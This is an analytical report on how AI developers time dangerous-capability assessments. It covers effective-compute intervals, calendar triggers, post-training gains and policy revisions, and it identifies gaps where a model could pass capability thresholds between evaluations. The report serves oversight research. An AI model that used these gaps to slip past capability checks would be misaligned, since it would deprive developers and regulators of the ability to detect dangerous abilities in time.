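To compare gains on different tests, Davidson and colleagues converted them into training compute. Their measure, the compute-equivalent gain, is the factor by which a developer would have had to increase training compute to get the same improvement without the enhancement. The calculation has three steps:

1. Measure the performance of a model trained with compute C.
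2. Add the enhancement and measure the performance again.
3. Estimate the compute, C′, that a model without the enhancement would need to reach the higher score.

compute-equivalent gain = C′ / C

"AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining" estimates post-training gains from published results rather than new experiments, so it can often give only a lower bound. For example, a GPT-3 model with 6 billion parameters wrote 100 answers to each maths problem, and a copy fine-tuned to judge answers picked the best. This beat a model with 175 billion parameters that answered once. The larger model had taken about 26 times as much compute to train, so the gain was equivalent to more than a 26-fold increase in training compute.

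Other estimates are based on the assumption that scores rise in proportion to the logarithm of compute. One group raised the judging model's score by 8 points by having people check every step of the solutions it learned from. In the same experiments, 200 times more compute had raised the score by 20 points, so the improvement was equivalent to about 8 times more compute (200^(8/20)).

| Enhancement | Compute-equivalent gain | One-time training cost | Cost of running the model |
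|---|---|---|---|
| Toolformer | More than 20 on facts, maths and dates; none on translation | 0.1% of the main run | Unchanged |
| Written reasoning (chain of thought) | More than 9 on many tests | None | 10x |
| Judging 100 answers | More than 26 on maths | 0.05% | 200x |
| LATS, an agent program | More than 10 on programming | None | About 80x |
| Imitating a larger model | About 10 on a range of tests | 2.5% | Unchanged |
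| Fine-tuning on cleaned scientific papers | About 5 on science, more than 67 on hard maths | 10% | Unchanged |

"AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining" reports that most of the post-training enhancements it studied improved performance by as much as a more than fivefold increase in training compute would, and that training for them typically cost under 1% of the main run. Taken at face value, one such technique would exceed Anthropic's fourfold interval without changing the model's effective compute as Anthropic measured it.

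The figures overstate the general effect, however. A calculator improves a model only at tasks that involve arithmetic, whereas more training compute improves it at nearly everything. Researchers also tend to publish results from the tests on which their technique does best. A gain can also be large because more compute hardly helps on that test. When Davidson and colleagues fitted a curve to one set of maths results, they got a gain of 1.2 million, which they considered implausible. Their estimate for written reasoning came from a family of models whose largest model was trained on too little text for its size, which made extra compute look less useful than it is. They found smaller gains when they repeated the calculation on newer models.

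A developer also cannot multiply the gains of several enhancements. On a set of school maths problems, fine-tuning on cleaned papers gave a gain of about 5x. Having the model also answer many times and submit its most common answer raised the total only to about 6x. On a test of science knowledge, the same addition raised the gain from 5x to 12x. For agents, the measure often cannot be calculated, because an unenhanced model of any size cannot, for example, operate a laboratory robot. Davidson and colleagues were not confident in any single estimate, but thought the estimates together showed that cheap enhancements could match a ten- to hundredfold increase in pretraining compute.

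Larger models often gain more from the same technique, so a technique that did little for Model A might work well on the larger Model B. This makes it risky to rely on an old assessment of A when judging B, even if the evaluator tested A with every technique then available.

### Reinforcement learning since 2024

Reasoning models made the problem larger. DeepSeek, a Chinese developer, gave unusually full figures in *DeepSeek-R1* (2025). It took a model that had completed only its main training run and used reinforcement learning on problems whose answers software can check. During this training, the model's average score on the 2024 AIME, a difficult maths competition for American school students, rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. The reinforcement learning took about 101,000 chip-hours, under 4% of the 2.8 million DeepSeek had reported for the original model.

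A developer that counted only operations would have recorded an increase of about 1.04x. Other abilities may not improve as much as maths, which suits a method that depends on checking answers automatically. Hacking tasks are similar, since software can tell whether an attack has worked. Laboratory work is harder to check, so gains there would probably be smaller.

Reinforcement learning runs have since grown. xAI wrote in July 2025 that it had trained Grok 4 with more than ten times the compute it had previously used for reinforcement learning. Anthropic's later definition of effective compute covers only the pretrained model, so neither DeepSeek's run nor xAI's larger one would count towards the fourfold interval, and the timing of a new assessment would normally depend on elapsed time.

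### Months as a substitute for a measurement

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) requires a full assessment if effective compute has grown 4x or if "six months' worth" of fine-tuning and other elicitation methods have accumulated. Anthropic explains in a footnote that it measures these methods in calendar time because it has no more precise metric for their effect, and that research on combining them with effective compute in one metric is ongoing. Google's *Frontier Safety Framework Version 1.0* had a similar clause for "every 3 months of fine-tuning progress", but did not specify whether a quarter in which Google did little fine-tuning would count.

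The six-month rule measures post-training gains well only if they arrive at a steady rate. At that rate, Anthropic's informal estimate of 3x a year implies 1.3x in three months and 1.7x in six. But the gains arrive unevenly. If someone publishes a much better agent program the week after an assessment, the developer has nearly six months before it must test its model with that program.

Scheduling assessments by date still has two advantages over scheduling them by any measure of training. It covers models already on sale, whose effective compute never grows because their weights do not change, and it covers techniques that other people invent. For the tests themselves, Davidson and colleagues advised evaluators to use the best enhancements available, treat the result as a lower bound and leave a safety buffer for later improvements.

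In the first year, Anthropic overran its three-month limit by three days, which it said gave its teams time to refine their elicitation and produced better evaluations. In October 2024 it extended the interval to six months "to avoid lower-quality, rushed elicitation". Anthropic added in the policy's changelog that the shorter interval had forced teams to prioritize frequent evaluations over more comprehensive testing and better methods.

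This reason is self-serving, since fewer assessments are also cheaper and less disruptive, but it has some quantitative support. If post-training gains grow 3x a year, the extra three months add a factor of about 1.3x between tests. A rushed evaluation can easily miss more than that. Anthropic admitted that some of its evaluations had left out written reasoning, the technique that gave a gain of more than 9x on many of the older tests. If the extra time lets evaluators include such a technique, they will probably know more about what the model can do, even though they test half as often.

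However, the benefit depends on how the teams use the time. In the same revision, Anthropic dropped its commitment to use 1% of training compute for elicitation. It instead adopted a general requirement to match the efforts of realistic attackers and, at a minimum, to do basic fine-tuning so that the model follows instructions, uses tools and refuses less.

### How outsiders read the new interval

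Zach Stein-Perlman, who compares AI companies' safety commitments, called the new timing weaker than the original. In *Anthropic rewrote its RSP* (2024), he wrote that six months seemed fine for now, but he expected it to become uncomfortable once models were closer to being dangerous and progress was faster, because a developer could then release a new model based on an evaluation several months old. He would have preferred that companies test the final model before release, but conceded that this delays the release and gives them a reason to rush.

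Stein-Perlman also objected to the word "routinely". Anthropic promised to check routinely whether either trigger had been met, without saying how often. He pointed out that if it checked every two months, it could find at five and a half months that no assessment was due and not check again until seven and a half.

An Anthropic employee who had worked on the update replied in the comments under *Anthropic rewrote its RSP* that the policy already amounted to an assessment at least every six months. Another reader thought this was not quite right, because the revision had changed what the interval measured. The 2023 rule implied that each round had to finish within three months of the last, which was awkward when nobody knew how long the tests would take, while the new rule seemed to set when a round had to start. Anthropic's policy says that testing and the decision that follows should ideally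 end within about a month of a trigger.

In Stein-Perlman's example, the result would therefore arrive after about eight and a half months, when post-training gains growing at 3x a year would have reached 2.2x. He accepted that Anthropic surely intended no more than six months, but he mainly complained that the wording made it hard to say exactly what the company had promised.

Stein-Perlman also did not believe Anthropic's claim that the risk of substantial under-elicitation was low. He quoted the company's report on Claude 3 Opus, which said that Anthropic expected more fine-tuning, better prompts and better scaffolding could improve the model "quite substantially". The Anthropic employee clarified that there had been significant under-elicitation, but that the model was too far below the thresholds for it to matter. This is reasonable for a model that far below, but a developer whose last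 model came closer to a threshold can safely wait less time before the next assessment. Under the 2025 policy, if a model is just below a threshold, the Responsible Scaling Officer may limit further training to less than the usual 4x until stronger safeguards are ready. The policy has no similar provision for shortening the six-month limit, though the Officer can order an assessment early.

### Compute multiples in months

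To compare the two kinds of trigger, a developer can convert a compute multiple into the time it takes at a given yearly growth in effective compute:

months = 12 × ln(multiple) / ln(yearly growth)

Epoch AI estimated in 2024 that the training compute of the most capable models was growing 4x to 5x a year. The table combines the 5x rate with different estimates of algorithmic efficiency, and also lists two growth rates from Anthropic's policies.

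| Growth in effective compute per year | 2x | 4x | 6x |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9x (compute 3x, efficiency 3x: Anthropic's 2026 illustration) | 3.8 months | 7.6 | 9.8 |
| 15x (compute 5x, efficiency 3x) | 3.1 | 6.1 | 7.9 |
| 30x (compute 5x, efficiency 6x) | 2.4 | 4.9 | 6.3 |
| 50x (compute 5x, efficiency 10x, including post-training) | 2.1 | 4.3 | 5.5 |
| 1,000x (Anthropic's 2025 mark for dramatic acceleration) | 1.2 | 2.4 | 3.1 |

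At 15x a year, effective compute doubles in about three months and quadruples in about six. Anthropic's original three-month rule would therefore normally have required an assessment after a doubling, and the 4x rule would have mattered only when the company made an unusually large jump in one training run. Under the six-month rule, the two triggers come due at about the same time. The change raised the typical growth in effective compute between assessments from about 2x to nearly 4x, in addition to the extra post-training gain. At 30x a year, the 4x rule comes due first, after about five months.

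These are averages for the industry's largest training runs. A single developer's effective compute stays almost flat between runs and then jumps, so the interval in months may be much longer or shorter than the table shows.

### What falls between two separate triggers

Suppose that Model B has 3.9 times the effective compute of the last model assessed, and that the last assessment was just under six months ago. Neither trigger requires a new one. But since that assessment, the developer has improved its fine-tuning and agent software, and other people have published better prompts. If these enhancements are equivalent to a 1.6x increase in effective compute, B's total gain over the last model is 3.9 × 1.6 = 6.2x. That exceeds a 6x buffer, like Google's or the one Anthropic aimed for in 2023.

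This case is plausible. At 15x a year, effective compute grows 3.9x in six months, and Anthropic's informal estimate puts six months of post-training gains at 1.7x, slightly more than the example needs. With Anthropic's lower figures for compute and efficiency, the total after six months is 5.9x, just within the buffer. After another month of testing, the total is about 8x. Under the earlier three-month rule, a model at 3.9x would have stayed within the buffer.

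The gap exists because each rule limits one kind of growth and ignores the other. If effective compute has grown by a factor of K and enhancements are equivalent to multiplying it by G, the model's total growth is K × G. Anthropic limited K to 4 and the time for enhancements to accumulate to six months, but it did not limit the product. With a reliable estimate of G, it could have required an assessment when the product reached 4. If effective compute grows 15x a year and enhancements add 3x, that would happen every 4.4 months instead of every six. The compute-equivalent gain is the obvious candidate for G, but it is hard to use in such a rule because it is above 20 on one test and 1 on another.

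When Anthropic adopted the six-month interval, it also replaced the fixed buffer with judgement. A full assessment had to show that a model was unlikely to reach a threshold "absent surprising advances in widely accessible post-training enhancements". Anthropic defined widely accessible techniques as those available to a moderately resourced group without confidential information or large amounts of custom infrastructure. Staff also had to forecast informally how much elicitation would improve before the next round. This forecast could cover the gap between the triggers only if staff allowed for growth in K and G together, and Anthropic acknowledged that these future effects were very difficult to estimate.

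### If AI speeds up AI research

A fixed number of months between assessments is a stable limit only while research progresses at a steady pace. Anthropic's 2025 policy included a capability threshold for AI speeding up progress so much that effective compute grows as much in one year as it normally would in two. At 35x a year, the rate Anthropic estimated for 2018 to 2024 with post-training included, that would be growth of about 1,000x in one year.

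Stein-Perlman noticed that this requires more than a doubling in the pace of research. If training compute keeps growing at the usual 4.2x a year, all of the acceleration has to come from better methods and post-training, which must progress 2.7 times as fast. If both speed up equally, post-training gains rise from 3x a year to about 19x. Six months of post-training gains would then be worth a little over 4x instead of 1.7x, as much as the whole effective compute interval between assessments.

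The compute trigger would offer some protection, since pretrained models would also improve faster and reach 4x after about four months. By then, post-training enhancements would have added another 2.7x, for a total of 10.6x since the last assessment. To keep post-training gains between assessments at 1.7x, Anthropic would have to assess its models every two and a quarter months, and testing would take about one of those months. AI might also speed up the evaluations, for instance by writing agent software and searching for better prompts, but trials with human participants would still take nearly as long.

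A developer might also be slow to notice the acceleration. Stein-Perlman remarked that by the time anyone had observed 1,000x growth over a full year, the current rate would already be higher. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) compares the pace of progress with the fastest the company has sustained over at least three model generations without significant help from AI. It counts an expected doubling as well as an observed one, which allows an earlier warning but depends on a forecast.

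Evidence from 2026 suggests that the question is becoming practical. In February, Anthropic concluded that Claude Opus 4.6 could not fully automate the work of an entry-level researcher at the company, but said that ruling this out with confidence was becoming increasingly difficult and more subjective than it would like. In its first risk report, published that month, it argued that the risk of catastrophe from its models automating research was very low. METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) found that the report did not adequately support this conclusion. That finding does not show that the risk was high or that post-training gains had sped up. But a developer that cannot rule out that AI is already accelerating its research also cannot assume that six months of enhancements are still worth 1.7x. Anthropic still follows the calendar,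 publishing a risk report every three to six months under its 2026 policy, according to GovAI.

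## Whether a fourfold to sixfold interval is close enough

Assessments are close enough together if no model's dangerous abilities can rise from just below the alarm to the capability threshold before the next assessment. The margins worked out earlier for a 4x interval and a 6x buffer are measured in effective compute, so they hold only if ability rises with effective compute at the rate the developer assumed when it set the alarm.

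Let S(E) be the score that a model with effective compute E gets on a test of a dangerous ability, A the alarm score, T the score that corresponds to the threshold, and I the interval. The spacing passes if

S(I × E) < T for every model with S(E) < A

Average gains cannot settle this, because one unusually large gain is enough to cause an overshoot.

### The data the test needs

To judge whether the interval is close enough, a developer needs a record of many successive models. For each pair, the record must include the compute multiple and both models' scores on the same dangerous capability test, with equally thorough elicitation. The developer also needs to know which score marks the threshold. Some of the scores are public because companies publish results when they release a model. Anderson-Samways, Ee and colleagues (2024) note in *Responsible Scaling* that Anthropic's report on Claude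 3 gave separate results for autonomy, biology and cyberattacks.

Outsiders cannot directly test whether a fourfold to sixfold interval is close enough because most of the compute multiples are missing. Epoch AI has much less data on the training compute of closed models than of open ones, especially for recent releases, according to a reply posted under *Introducing the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)*. Outsiders therefore measure general ability instead of dangerous ability, and they study open model families whose training compute they can calculate.

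The main measure of general ability is the Epoch Capabilities Index, which Epoch AI built by combining scores from many benchmarks. This is justified because models that rank high on one benchmark usually rank high on others. Across 17 benchmarks, Epoch AI found a median rank correlation of 0.73, and 0.68 between benchmarks from different categories. But rank correlation ignores the size of the gaps between models, which the spacing test depends on. Two benchmarks can put ten models in the same order even if the top model leads by a wide margin on one and a narrow margin on the other.

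### Gains from larger pretraining runs

METR's time horizon, introduced in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), is the most widely used measure of ability that researchers have related to compute. A model's horizon is the time a skilled person needs for tasks that the model completes half the time. The current version uses 228 software tasks, according to *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (2026), a statistical critique of the measure. It gives GPT-4 a horizon of about four minutes.

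Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, wrote the horizon, Y, as

Y = F(A × C)

where C is training compute and A is a multiplier for better algorithms. A × C is effective compute, so the formula contains the same assumption as the interval rules, that effective compute alone determines ability. If F is a power law, every 4x increase lengthens the horizon by the same factor.

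The test used Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5, two families whose developers varied the size of the model and kept the methods much the same. With a separate starting level for each family and benchmark, a single shared slope accounted for 90.6% of the remaining variation in 30 data points. The curve flattened for the largest models, possibly because Meta trained every Llama 3.1 model on the same text, which left the biggest with too little text for its size. Replacing each model's compute with the amount that a well-balanced run would need to reach the same loss raised the share to 94.9%. The slope was about 0.45, so the horizon grows as effective compute to the power of 0.45.

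The capability scores in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* give a second estimate. The researchers fitted METR's horizons to their scores on about 60% of the models and checked the fit on the rest, with an R² of 0.85 (a perfect fit would be 1). The horizon in minutes is

exp(3.69 × M − 4.58)

where M is the capability score. Multiplying 3.69 by k, the gain in M from extra compute, gives another value for the exponent. The next table shows how much longer the horizon would become over each developer's original interval.

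| Source of the exponent | Exponent | 2x | 4x | 6x |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whitfill and colleagues | 0.45 | 1.4x | 1.9x | 2.3x |
| *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, k from LLaMA 3.1 | 0.44 | 1.4x | 1.8x | 2.2x |
| *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, average k | 0.62 | 1.5x | 2.4x | 3.0x |
| *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, k from LLaMA 2 | 0.74 | 1.7x | 2.8x | 3.8x |

These gains are modest, but they vary enough between rows to determine whether a 4x interval is close enough. Suppose a developer believes that a model with an eight-hour horizon on hacking tasks would be dangerous, and it wants a 6x buffer. If it assumes an exponent of 0.45, it sets the alarm at about 3.5 hours. A model just under the alarm then reaches 6.7 hours at the next assessment, which is still below the danger threshold. If the true exponent is 0.62 or 0.74, the model reaches 8.4 or 9.9 hours, so it crosses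 the threshold even though the developer tested on schedule.

A developer can measure the exponent for its own models, which would remove much of this uncertainty, but it cannot know whether the exponent will hold for the next, larger model. The public evidence suggests that it tends to fall, which is the safer direction. The Llama 3.1 models share their training text, so their compute multiples follow from their sizes. The 70-billion-parameter model took 8.75 times as much compute as the 8-billion model, and the 405-billion model took 5.8 times as much as the 70-billion model, almost exactly Google's interval. Epoch AI gives the three models 115.4, 125.5 and 129.0 on the index, a gain of about 3.2 points per doubling of compute from the first model to the second and 1.4 from the second to the third. The uncertainty intervals are wide, and the shortage of text probably explains part of the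 slowdown. But a developer that had set its buffer from the steeper early gain would have left itself extra room.

GPT-4.5, which OpenAI released in February 2025, supports the same conclusion. Epoch AI notes that OpenAI used to multiply training compute by about 100 with each whole-number generation, so the half generation from GPT-4 to GPT-4.5 suggests an increase of roughly 10x. OpenAI has not confirmed that figure. If methods also improved threefold a year, effective compute grew about 90x in the two years between the models, and the average k implies a gain of 0.76 on the scale of *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*. The actual gain was 0.49, from 1.60 to 2.09, which is much closer to the 0.54 implied by the lower k from LLaMA 3.1.

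For pretraining scale-ups, the public data contain no sign of a sudden jump within a 4x or 6x step, and some evidence that the steps are shrinking. But Whitfill and colleagues had only two model families and did not consider the evidence decisive. They estimated the Qwen horizons from benchmark scores instead of running METR's tasks, and their direct measurements of Llama were less careful than METR's usual ones. The data also cover only software tasks and general benchmarks, so they would not reveal whether a model that improved smoothly at software had improved abruptly at planning the production of a pathogen. Researchers also still dispute whether abilities on individual tasks appear suddenly.

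### Gains after pretraining

Models that OpenAI and others released after September 2024 are a problem for compute intervals. Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025) estimates that GPT-5, released in August 2025, very likely took less compute in its final training run than GPT-4.5 had. Yet GPT-5 is clearly ahead on the index, scoring 150.0 to GPT-4.5's 137.6 (90% interval 134.9 to 139.4). Its lead over GPT-4.5 is larger than GPT-4.5's lead over GPT-4, even though it probably used less compute.

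Epoch AI explains that developers used to spend about 100 times as much compute on pretraining as on post-training. The techniques behind reasoning models made extra post-training compute at least as useful as extra pretraining compute, and let a developer cut pretraining roughly tenfold and get the same performance. In Epoch AI's rough example, a developer that had spent $200 million on pretraining and $2 million on post-training could match the result with $20 million on pretraining and $2 million on post-training. OpenAI did not apply the new techniques to a model as large as GPT-4.5, probably because the experiments would have taken too long while Anthropic's models were beating its own at coding.

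GPT-4.5 had already shown that pretraining scale improves performance less in some fields than in others. It scores higher than Anthropic's smaller Claude 3.6 Sonnet on the general index, but Josh You of Epoch AI told the newsletter Transformer (*Where have the really big AI models gone?*) that he believed OpenAI thought GPT-4.5 was worse at coding.

Suppose OpenAI had last assessed GPT-4.5 and was deciding whether GPT-5 was due for an assessment. The answer depends on the rule:

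| Rule | Growth from GPT-4.5 to GPT-5 | Assessment due? |
|---|---|---|
| 4x in operations used | Less than 1x | No |
| 4x in the effective compute of the pretrained model (Anthropic, from October 2024) | Probably less than 1x | Probably not |
| Six months since the last assessment | Just over five months | No |
| 4x in effective compute, judged by the finished model's scores | About 28x | Yes |

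The 28x comes from the 0.56 gain in capability score and the average k, and the other values of k give 16x to 106x. This figure overstates the effect of training, because a reasoning model also uses more compute when it answers. The comparison is also hypothetical, because OpenAI had given up its 2x rule by then and had released other models between these two. But the example shows that both rules Anthropic was using in 2025 could have missed a gain several times larger than a 6x buffer.

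The same conversion gives a fairer picture when it follows OpenAI's reasoning models one after another.

| Step | Time between releases | Gain on Epoch's index | Gain in capability score | As an effective compute multiple |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o to o1 | 7 months | 13.9 | 0.51 | 21x (13x to 70x) |
| o1 to o3 | 4 months | 4.4 | 0.23 | 3.9x (3.2x to 6.8x) |
| o3 to GPT-5 | Under 4 months | 2.9 | 0.14 | 2.3x (2.0x to 3.2x) |

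The move from GPT-4o to o1, OpenAI's first full reasoning model, spanned several intervals of effective compute. If o1 had the same pretraining as GPT-4o and ten times the post-training, its total compute would have been only about 9% higher, although OpenAI has not published the figures. A developer that assessed every release would still have seen an intermediate result from o1-preview, which came out in September 2024 and scored 135.8, about halfway between GPT-4o and o1. But o1-preview scored 6.7 points higher than the version of GPT-4o released five weeks earlier.

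The large jump came when developers first used the technique. Later models extended it in steps no larger than an interval or so, although Epoch AI cites an estimate that developers were scaling this kind of training tenfold every four months. In September 2025, Epoch AI expected that this pace could not last much more than a year. If this pattern is general, a new post-training method calls for an assessment as soon as the developer has a working model, however little compute it took. In its 2023 framework, OpenAI promised to run evaluations after any major algorithmic breakthrough.

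Operations alone would have been an especially poor guide. Most of the best models in the two and a half years after GPT-4, including o3, used less than three times GPT-4's training compute. A rule triggered by a 4x or 6x increase in operations alone would probably have required OpenAI to assess GPT-4.5 but not the more capable o3. The capability score rose by 0.91 from GPT-4 to o3, equivalent to an effective compute multiple of about 225x. Epoch AI also found dramatic improvements on the leading benchmarks from GPT-3 to GPT-4 and from GPT-4 to GPT-5, although only the earlier step followed the old pattern of a hundredfold increase in compute.

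### Whether months cover the difference

Developers relied on a calendar-time trigger for these gains, and the METR and Epoch series can be used to test it. These series record what the best available models could do at each date, so they combine the effects of pretraining and post-training.

From 2019 to 2025 the longest time horizon doubled about every seven months, and METR's researchers identified a possible speed-up to four months in 2024. In six months, the horizon grows 1.8x at the slower rate and 2.8x at the faster one. According to the exponents in the table above, a 6x buffer in effective compute corresponds to a 2.2x to 3.8x increase in horizon. With the exponent of 0.45 that Whitfill and colleagues measured, the buffer is 2.3x, and a model improving at the faster rate would exceed it within six months. With the average exponent from *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, the buffer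 is 3.0x, which is just enough for six months at the faster rate, not counting the time evaluators need for the tests.

Epoch AI's index gives nearly the same result. Since the first reasoning models, the highest score has risen by 14 points a year, compared with 6 points a year for models without reasoning training. GPT-4 and GPT-5 are 1.05 apart on the scale of *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* and about 24 points apart on the index, so a 6x buffer is worth roughly 7 points. In six months, reasoning models gain 7 points, which uses up the whole buffer, while models without reasoning training gain 3 points, less than half of it. A three-month limit would leave reasoning models with half the buffer.

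The agreement between the index and the capability scores is only partial confirmation, because they come from the same method and much of the same data. Both also follow the industry's best model at each date. A single developer's models improve in larger and less regular steps than the industry's best, so that developer's worst interval is probably worse than these averages.

### A simulated attack with 32 steps

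The closest thing to public evidence on a dangerous ability itself comes from the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models. On its 32-step simulated attack, Claude Opus 4.6 completed 16 steps on average. Weeks later, Claude Mythos Preview completed all 32 steps in 3 of 10 attempts.

Between Opus 4.6 and Mythos Preview, Anthropic's models went from completing half of a long simulated attack, on average, to sometimes completing all of it, in less time than either of Anthropic's calendar intervals. Nobody outside Anthropic knows the ratio of effective compute between the two models, so the comparison does not show whether a 4x rule would have been enough. If Mythos Preview had ten times the effective compute of Opus 4.6, a 4x rule would have required an assessment partway through training, and the evaluators might have seen an intermediate result. If it had twice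 as much, the rule would have allowed the whole gain to happen between assessments. The result also does not show that a model crossed a capability threshold, since a simulation may be easier than a real target.

The figures are hard to compare. An average of 16 steps could come from attempts that all stopped in the middle, or from a mix of early failures and near successes. Three successes in ten attempts are statistically consistent with a true success rate from about 7% to 65%.

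Completion rates make poor alarms for long tasks because small gains at each step compound, as in the ten-step attack described earlier. *Two AI Metrics Diverged* (2026) describes a task with n independent steps, each of which the model gets wrong with probability ε. The chance of finishing is (1 − ε)ⁿ, so the model's horizon, the longest task it finishes half the time, is about 0.69 / ε steps. If errors per step fall as a power law in compute, the horizon rises as a power law too. The steps of a real attack are not equally hard or independent, but the calculation still helps in deciding where to set an alarm.

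Suppose a developer sets the threshold at finishing a 32-step attack in 30% of attempts, which requires an error rate of 3.7% per step. With an exponent of 0.45, a model 6x below the threshold makes errors on 8.3% of steps and finishes about 6% of its attempts. In ten attempts, evaluators would see no successes about half the time and could easily conclude that the model was nowhere near the threshold. The average number of steps completed, about 10 out of 32, would be a much clearer warning. For an ability like this, an interval of 4x is useful only if the evaluators score partial progress or run many more attempts.

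### The choice of 2x, 4x and 6x

None of the three original frameworks derives its multiple, and neither does Anthropic's review of its first year. To derive one, a company would have to start from the chance of overshoot it was willing to accept. *Scaling AI Safely*, the Federation of American Scientists' review of the Anthropic and OpenAI policies, criticised both companies for never stating how much risk they would accept.

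Anderson-Samways and colleagues, at the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, proposed numbers that could fill the gap. Regulators in other industries set the maximum tolerable frequency of accidents that kill 1,000 people or more at between 1 in 10,000 and 1 in 10 billion a year. The researchers suggested the same range for the level at which a model needs Anthropic's strictest safeguards, but did not apply it to the spacing of assessments. To apply it there, suppose that an undetected overshoot had a 1% chance of leading to such a catastrophe within a year. The chance of an undetected overshoot would then have to be under 1% a year to stay within the most lenient tolerance, 1 in 10,000. No developer could show that from public data, because the exponents above differ by more than half.

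Outside critics mostly focused on other parts of the frameworks. Anderson-Samways and colleagues called Anthropic's monitoring during training "decently strong" and criticized only what happened after deployment. They described the interval as a 4x jump in computing power, without the word "effective", and a developer that read it that way would have had no reason to assess GPT-5. Zach Stein-Perlman objected to the timing rules in Anthropic's 2024 revision, but his complaints were about the six months and the loose schedule for checking the triggers.

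Zvi Mowshowitz, who blogs as thezvi, compared the intervals in 2023, calling OpenAI's promise to evaluate at every doubling "great" and contrasting it with Anthropic's 4x. In a run that increases effective compute a hundredfold, the 2x rule requires six assessments, Anthropic's 4x rule three and Google's 6x rule two. He also thought closer spacing could achieve only so much, because the greatest danger was that something discontinuous would happen in exactly the situations that mattered most. He added that no small team could draw out a model's capabilities as well as the internet will after release, so developers should set their thresholds lower to allow for it. That is an argument for a larger buffer as well as a shorter interval, and the evidence on post-training supports it. Even a 2x interval would not have made GPT-5 due for an assessment under a rule that counted operations.

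The Federation of American Scientists questioned the theory behind the spacing, though it did not discuss the spacing itself. It considered the capabilities that further scaling would bring hard to predict with confidence, and wrote in 2024 that "it wouldn't be surprising if smaller models emerge with better capabilities". GPT-5, which OpenAI built by post-training a smaller model than GPT-4.5, fits that description. The Federation also judged both policies not conservative enough, mainly because of their safeguards.

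Anthropic came closest to answering these doubts. When it admitted in October 2024 that it could not predict its safety buffer with confidence, it argued that the risk was minimal "at present, where capability improvements happen more smoothly with scale". For pretraining, this claim agrees with the Llama and Qwen results published later. But Anthropic made it five weeks after OpenAI released o1-preview, and the largest gains of the following year came from methods that needed little additional scale. Anthropic relied on a six-month limit to cover those gains, but at the pace of 2024 and 2025, six months was enough to use up most or all of a 6x buffer.

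## How the interval clauses were rewritten from 2024 to 2026

Between February 2025 and February 2026, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic each removed the compute multiple from their rules for when to assess a model. Google and OpenAI each did so in a single revision. Anthropic first changed its 4x figure from a schedule for assessments during training to a screening test for which models needed a full assessment, then removed it. The companies now time their assessments mainly by releases, publication dates and their own judgement that a model has become much more capable.

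### Anthropic's screening test

From October 2024, Anthropic assessed models in two steps. A preliminary assessment determined whether a model was "notably more capable" than the last one to undergo a comprehensive assessment. A model qualified if it reached either a 4x increase in effective compute (judged by automated tests) or six months of accumulated post-training improvements. The Responsible Scaling Officer could also order a comprehensive assessment. For any other model, Anthropic wrote, "no further testing is necessary".

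The comprehensive assessment had four parts. Staff had to:

- identify the most likely ways in which someone could use the model to cause a catastrophe
- run tests that gave strong evidence that the model lacked the necessary skills
- show that researchers with a realistic attacker's resources could not get useful results from it
- forecast how its scores would change before the next round

The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer then decided whether the model was far enough below the capability thresholds.

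In 2023, the 4x rule had explicitly applied during a training run, but the new text had no such clause. In the earlier example, the last model assessed had 10 units of effective compute and the next will have 100. The old rule required an assessment at 40 units. Under the new one, Anthropic planned to track effective compute during pretraining, so its staff might well notice at 40 units that a comprehensive assessment was due. But it had promised only to check "routinely". If staff first checked the finished model, they would begin the comprehensive assessment at ten times the effective compute of the last model assessed, well past the 6x buffer Anthropic had aimed for in 2023.

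Anthropic kept one firm rule for unfinished models. If it had found that a model needed stronger security than the company could yet provide, it would monitor later models during pretraining and pause training of any that became as capable. This rule limits the damage after an assessment has found this need, but it does not make the assessment happen sooner.

Under the screening test, Anthropic could also release some new models without a comprehensive assessment. Suppose it releases three models, two months apart, with 15, 24 and 38 units. None reaches 40, so it could release the first two after automated tests alone. The third would need a comprehensive assessment because six months would have passed. Under the 2023 policy, an assessment would have been due after three months, before the second release. Small increases still added up, because Anthropic always measured from the last model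 it had assessed comprehensively. If the releases had come faster, a fourth model with 45 units would have triggered the compute rule, despite having only 1.2 times the effective compute of the third.

The same revision changed the burden of proof. In 2023, Anthropic had written its tests in advance, and a model that did not trigger them could continue. From 2024, Anthropic had to make the case that a model was far enough from each threshold. If it could not, it would "act as though the model has surpassed the Capability Threshold", apply the stronger safeguards and check the model against the next level. It accepted that for a substantial period it might be unable to rule out the risk, even though its models were not demonstrably close to a threshold.

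This rule partly replaced the 6x buffer, which Anthropic dropped at the same time. Safeguards take effect when there is no longer enough evidence that a model is safe, which should normally happen before the model reaches the threshold. The size of this margin in effective compute depends on how good the tests are and how strictly the company judges them, and Anthropic gave no estimate.

For research automation, Anthropic added a trigger based on what a model could do. It treated the thresholds as ruled out until a model could carry out a wide range of software tasks that take an expert two to eight hours, and would then begin testing for the thresholds themselves. Hacking had no threshold, and Anthropic promised only to test for it before or after deployment.

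Anthropic gave its reasons in a changelog. It wrote that tests fixed in advance "may miss emerging risks or be overly conservative", and that its most accurate tests changed too often for its board to approve each one. In the first year, for example, Anthropic had replaced the placeholder tasks in its autonomy evaluation with what it considered a stronger set, then found that the old policy arguably required a formal amendment. It gave much the same reasons for dropping the fixed buffer and extending the three-month limit as it had in its review of the first year. Anthropic did not mention the loss of the mid-training clause in either document.

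The next two versions did not change the timing, so the 4x screening test lasted sixteen months. Version 2.1, in March 2025, added capability thresholds and withdrew a promise to define the tests for each safety level before building models that reached the level below it. Version 2.2, in May 2025, changed a footnote about which insiders the company's security had to stop.

### Anthropic's Risk Reports since February 2026

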